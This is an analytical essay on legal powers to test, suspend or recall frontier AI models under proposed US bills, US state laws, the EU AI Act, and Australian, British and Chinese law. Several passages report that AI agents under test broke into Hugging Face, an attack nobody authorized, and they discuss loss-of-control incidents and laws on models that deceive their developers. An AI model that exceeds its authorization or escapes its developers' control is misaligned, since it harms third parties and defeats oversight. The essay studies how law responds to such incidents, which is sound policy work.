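Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after an incident, so it could not have suspended Fable 5 over a bypass that researchers had only demonstrated. But the incident need not be serious. Some kinds of incident require ten deaths or $100 million in damage, while a "loss-of-control scenario" requires only that a system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include an AI agent that deletes the wrong files. The Secretary's order would have to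 be proportionate, which offers some protection.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to authorizing what Commerce did in June, because it would let the Secretary act before any harm occurred. Unlike Lutnick's letter, an order under the Act would have to include an explanation of its basis and the conditions for ending it, and Commerce would have to publish any final order.

However, the Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. No court could review it during that time, except on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end before any judge considered whether the danger was real. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

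Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before Commerce could act, which is unsurprising given that the company lost two models because of a letter on a Friday evening. Judges can issue urgent orders within hours, so the requirement need not prevent a quick response in a crisis, but Commerce would have to assemble its evidence while the model was still running. It might be better to let Commerce act at once and require a judge's approval within a few days.

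An unusual clause in the FRONTIER Act also makes the Act's emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the President, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A President who used another statute for that purpose would be acting against the will of Congress, as Truman did. But the clause covers only that kind of risk, so an official could still use export controls by citing a lesser danger. This gives officials a reason to understate the threat.

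Most of the bill concerns ordinary supervision. Its middle tier would require companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a federally licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. The bill does not expressly require developers to follow the verifier's recommendations, though Commerce might be able to do so by regulation.

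Two gaps could weaken this system. First, a model counts as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill would therefore not cover a small model trained on genetic data, which Biden's reporting requirement covered at a thousandth of that threshold. Second, the bill provides no money for government testing. Its predecessor, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, would have authorized ten times the budget of Commerce's testing office, or $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

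Gottheimer's bill is the only one of the five known to guarantee government testers access to every covered model before release. He had complained that Trump's June order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)), and he argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, which should help the bill survive a First Amendment challenge.

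None of these proposals expressly lets officials order a developer to weaken its safeguards. The risk that officials would press for weaker safeguards anyway is greatest under Gottheimer's bill, because a release would generally depend on recommendations from the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Unless Congress limits those recommendations to reducing danger, the agency could use a pending review to seek a less restricted model for the military.

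### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

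Their bill might not have applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The government could answer the first point, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and an attack on another company's computers is outside that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable argument that the exception applied.

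The second point is harder to answer for the unreleased model. The bill also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, no model is covered in the year it comes out. Homeland Security could try to fix these definitions by rule, but it would be easier for Congress to do so first.

The FRONTIER Act handles the breach better because it covers internal use and requires a report within 72 hours of "loss of control" of a frontier model. Its exclusion for designed evaluations applies only to a separate category, models that deceive their developers. Nobody had authorized the models to hack Hugging Face, though OpenAI might argue that they were following instructions to hack. An emergency order would be less certain, because Commerce would have to show that further testing threatened more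 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic's draft would probably have the same result, since it requires reports of major incidents and lets a judge halt a model's use as well as its release. Gottheimer's review would come too late for a model still in testing. The Senate draft's power to block releases would also come too late, although its proposed duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks might cover dangerous tests, depending on the wording. A law that applies only from release would not have covered the more capable of the two models.

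### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Hugging Face breach probably would not have counted as a loss of control under SB 53, because the law's definition requires a death or bodily injury.

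New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring annual independent audits, the first such state requirement according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

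None of these laws gives state officials a right to test a model. Illinois relies on private auditors, and the other two states rely mainly on what developers tell them. A state could probably go further under its police power, though it would face the same constitutional objections as Congress and would have few experts to do the testing.

### Displacing state law

Congress can override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws protecting children and general laws that do not target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

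The text may not have the effect described in the sponsor's summary. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", and a court would give the wording of the statute more weight than the summary. The clause also does not mention outright bans on releasing dangerous models. A state might therefore be unable to require a safety report but still be free to forbid a model's release, unless a court found that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

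States can keep some authority even where federal preemption is broad, as in nuclear law. Federal law controls reactor safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic. States could similarly restrict data centers over their use of electricity and water. In November, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

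The President can do much less without Congress. His task force is likely to argue in court that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it the power to regulate the subject.

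### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. He has just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, so the bill will have a powerful sponsor if he has to reintroduce it.

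The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, but its authors may now disagree about preemption. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI models for three years, while the bill's preemption covers fewer subjects and has no end date. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed a "federal floor" that would preempt only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues write that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A single national standard was much of what the original bill offered industry and Republicans in return for new duties. With only a floor, developers would still face stricter rules in California or New York, and Trahan would have more trouble getting the Republican votes she needs.

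Emergency powers may be easier to agree on than preemption, since Republicans have backed both House versions and Cruz is negotiating a third. But Trump disavowed mandatory licensing in June, and he has little reason to sign a law that would make him justify suspending a model when he can already do it by letter. States face fewer obstacles. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so developers' next binding duties may well come from state law.

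## Powers of governments outside the United States

The European Union already has most of the powers that the bills in Congress would create. Its AI Act, a 2024 statute that applies directly in all 27 member states, lets the European Commission question the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and ask for it to be taken off the market. The Commission does not have to declare an emergency first. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

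The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also keep technical documents, though some open-source developers are exempt from this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting requirement.

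### From questions to recall

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by demanding the documents that developers have to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each demand.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to test a model itself when a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must first consult a board of member states. The Office can get access through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model) or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

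Article 92 does not mention weights, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which implements it, lists access to weights, to the computers that host the model and to the model's internal state while it runs. Testers can have as much access as the developer's own employees, and they can require the developer to switch off any logging of their activity. An American official seeking the same access under the Defense Production Act would have to read its power to inspect property very broadly. The EU regulation leaves unclear whether testers may take a copy of the weights.

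Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence. However, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask for new safeguards, while the clause on withdrawal mentions no evaluation. Read literally, the article makes it easier to request a withdrawal than new safeguards. A court would probably still want strong evidence for a withdrawal, because every measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and EU law requires proportionality.

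Article 93 calls all of these "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

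The July regulation also lets the Commission suspend a model urgently. If the Commission sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and finds an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep the model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. This is the nearest European equivalent to the letter that suspended Fable 5, although the Commission would have to identify an apparent breach, and EU law would require it to give reasons.

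A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself the power to impose an emergency ban. The AI Act required it to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and "procedural safeguards" for fines, and neither phrase clearly covers such a ban. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a withdrawal, so its regulation only allows it to act sooner. Both arguments are reasonable, but Article 101 also supports the developer's case because it does not list defying an urgent order as grounds for a fine.

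### What the Commission has done since August

So far the Commission has mostly requested information from companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor a model after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

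The document's title, "Simple request for information", may have misled some recipients. According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. Under Article 91, however, the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its next reported step, on November 6, was to send OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what had happened in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that officials lacked the full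 picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

If she is right, asking the same developers more questions may not help much. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims itself, then move to evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary. In November, Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step, although news reports had called the inquiry an investigation since October.

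The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which helps OpenAI with the unreleased model involved in the breach. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that the attack affected a real company, Hugging Face. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended an attack on Hugging Face.

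OpenAI therefore seems to have the better argument about the unreleased model, but it cannot use the exclusion for a model that was already on sale in Europe. The European Commission can also ask whether the same weak controls endanger OpenAI's released models. It acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

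### Reaching a developer abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps its documents and deals with the AI Office. (There is an exception for some open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.)

The European Commission cannot send inspectors into a data center in California. If an American developer refuses access, the Commission has to rely on fines, and American courts have traditionally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments. The Commission could still collect from assets in Europe, where OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries. A developer that leaves the European market avoids most future demands, but the Commission has five years to fine it for what it did before leaving.

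A European order to withdraw a model would be easier to confine than the American suspension of Fable 5. Lutnick's order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check, whereas a European order would depend on where the model is offered. A developer could comply by blocking European customers while still serving Americans.

The AI Act is of little use to a government that wants weaker safeguards. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and Article 93 refers to reducing risks. A European defense ministry that wanted an unrestricted model would need a contract or a national law.

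### Australia's power to step in

Australia has no equivalent statute for AI models, but its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the government take over a company's response to a serious incident. Under Part 3A of that Act, the Home Affairs Minister must be satisfied of four things:

- An incident has happened, is happening or is imminent.
- It has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset such as a hospital or a power grid.
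- There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security.
- No other regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

The minister can then authorize officials to demand information from a company or direct it to take an action such as disconnecting a server. The minister can authorize a direction only if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and the direction must be proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying a direction can lead to two years in prison.

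The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, may enter a company's systems, install programs, change or delete data and disconnect computers, but only in response to a cyber incident and only if directing the company to act would not work. The minister authorizing the intervention needs the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister, and must normally consult the company first. An authorization lasts at most 20 days.

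The Act does not cover an AI developer just because it builds a powerful model. But data storage and processing is one of the Act's critical sectors, and a commercial data center that serves a government agency can be a critical asset. Officials can also direct other Australian data centers in the sector when an incident threatens a critical asset elsewhere. A center that only trains its owner's models is harder to bring under the Act because it sells no service. The Act does not treat infrastructure outside Australia as critical, so if a model running in Virginia attacked a Sydney hospital, officials could direct the hospital or its Australian cloud provider to cut the connection, but they could not switch off the model.

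Part 3A also applies only in response to incidents, so a government could not use it for routine testing before a release. It would not normally help an official who wanted fewer safeguards, except perhaps if a model that ran part of the power grid had caused the incident by refusing commands.

Parliament excluded Part 3A decisions from the statute that Australians ordinarily use to challenge officials. A company can still go to the High Court, because the Constitution lets that court restrain federal officers who exceed their powers. The government is not publicly known to have used Part 3A against an AI developer.

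### Britain's emergency regulations and secret notices

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or (in the case of war or terrorism) security. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning an activity or confiscating property without compensation. An AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals would qualify, and ministers could close a British data center in response.

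Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing laws are too slow or possibly too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down, including for violating human rights. These limits make the Act a poor basis for supervising AI in ordinary times. Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new statute.

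The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the UK government serve notices on telecommunications operators even when there is no emergency, and a company that receives one generally may not reveal it. Companies that run chatbots probably count as operators, because the Act defines communications to include signals "between a person and a thing" and covers services that help people create or store communications.

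The best-known type of British notice is the technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one demanding access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers and challenged the notice before a specialist tribunal. A similar notice could require an AI developer to keep the ability to hand over users' conversations, but it would be poorly suited to demanding safety tests, which are unrelated to warrants.

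A national security notice seems more likely to cover testing. It can require an operator in the United Kingdom to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service do its work. The government could argue that this includes letting GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, test a model's hacking ability, and GCHQ might be able to use the same wording to demand a model for its own operations. The argument is untested in public. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve either kind of notice as necessary and proportionate before the government can serve it.

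Britain's AI Security Institute uses none of these powers. It is part of a government department and tests models with developers' agreement, so a developer could refuse without breaking the law. Its access to Fable 5 before the launch was also voluntary.

A newer proposal, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would come closer to creating a standing shutdown power. Introduced in November 2025, it would regulate large data centers and let ministers direct their operators to act when a threat to the operators' systems endangers national security. As introduced, the bill was about protecting networks, so it would fit an order to disconnect a hacked data center but not an order to stop training a model that nobody had hacked.

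### China's approval before release

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, so this is the most heavily used of the powers compared here.

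The assessment covers political content as well as safety. Services must uphold "core socialist values", and a developer that finds illegal output must stop it and correct the model, for instance by retraining it. Under national technical requirements published in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The American government has no general power to set either threshold for a public model.

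The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally. Authorities can block a foreign service that breaks the rules. During an inspection, developers must explain their training data and algorithms and give officials technical support.

Other Chinese laws impose duties to help the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or state security officials seek data for national security or a criminal investigation. It defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which includes model weights. Neither law expressly allows officials to order a developer to train a new model, but it would be risky for a company to rely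 on that omission.

Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and under the Data Security Law, decisions in national security reviews of data activities are final. A developer is therefore much less likely to win a case in China than in the other three jurisdictions.

### The four compared

| Power | Trigger | Reach | Court control | Known use on AI developers |
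|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Checking compliance or a systemic risk | Any developer on the EU market | Court of Justice reviews decisions and fines | Information requests since August 2026 |
| Australia: Part 3A | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure | Infrastructure in Australia, including many data centers | Limited, mainly through the constitution | None |
| UK: emergency regulations | Emergency happening or about to happen | People and property in the UK | Courts can strike regulations down | None |
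| UK: secret notices | National security or help with warrants | Telecommunications operators, some of them abroad | Judicial Commissioner approves first | None, but notices are secret |
| China: assessment and registration | Offering a public service | Services offered in mainland China | Weak | Hundreds of registrations |

Of the four, only the EU and China have rules written for AI models that apply before anything goes wrong. Chinese officials have more control over a release, since European developers need no approval to launch a model. The EU's powers are more useful for learning how a model works, and a court can overrule the officials who use them.

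All four governments can restrict a model within their own borders more easily than they can obtain one from abroad. The weights and engineers for most of the leading American models are in the United States, so a foreign government has to use access to its market as leverage. Britain has an unusual advantage with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the British testing institute still has to ask the company for access to its models.
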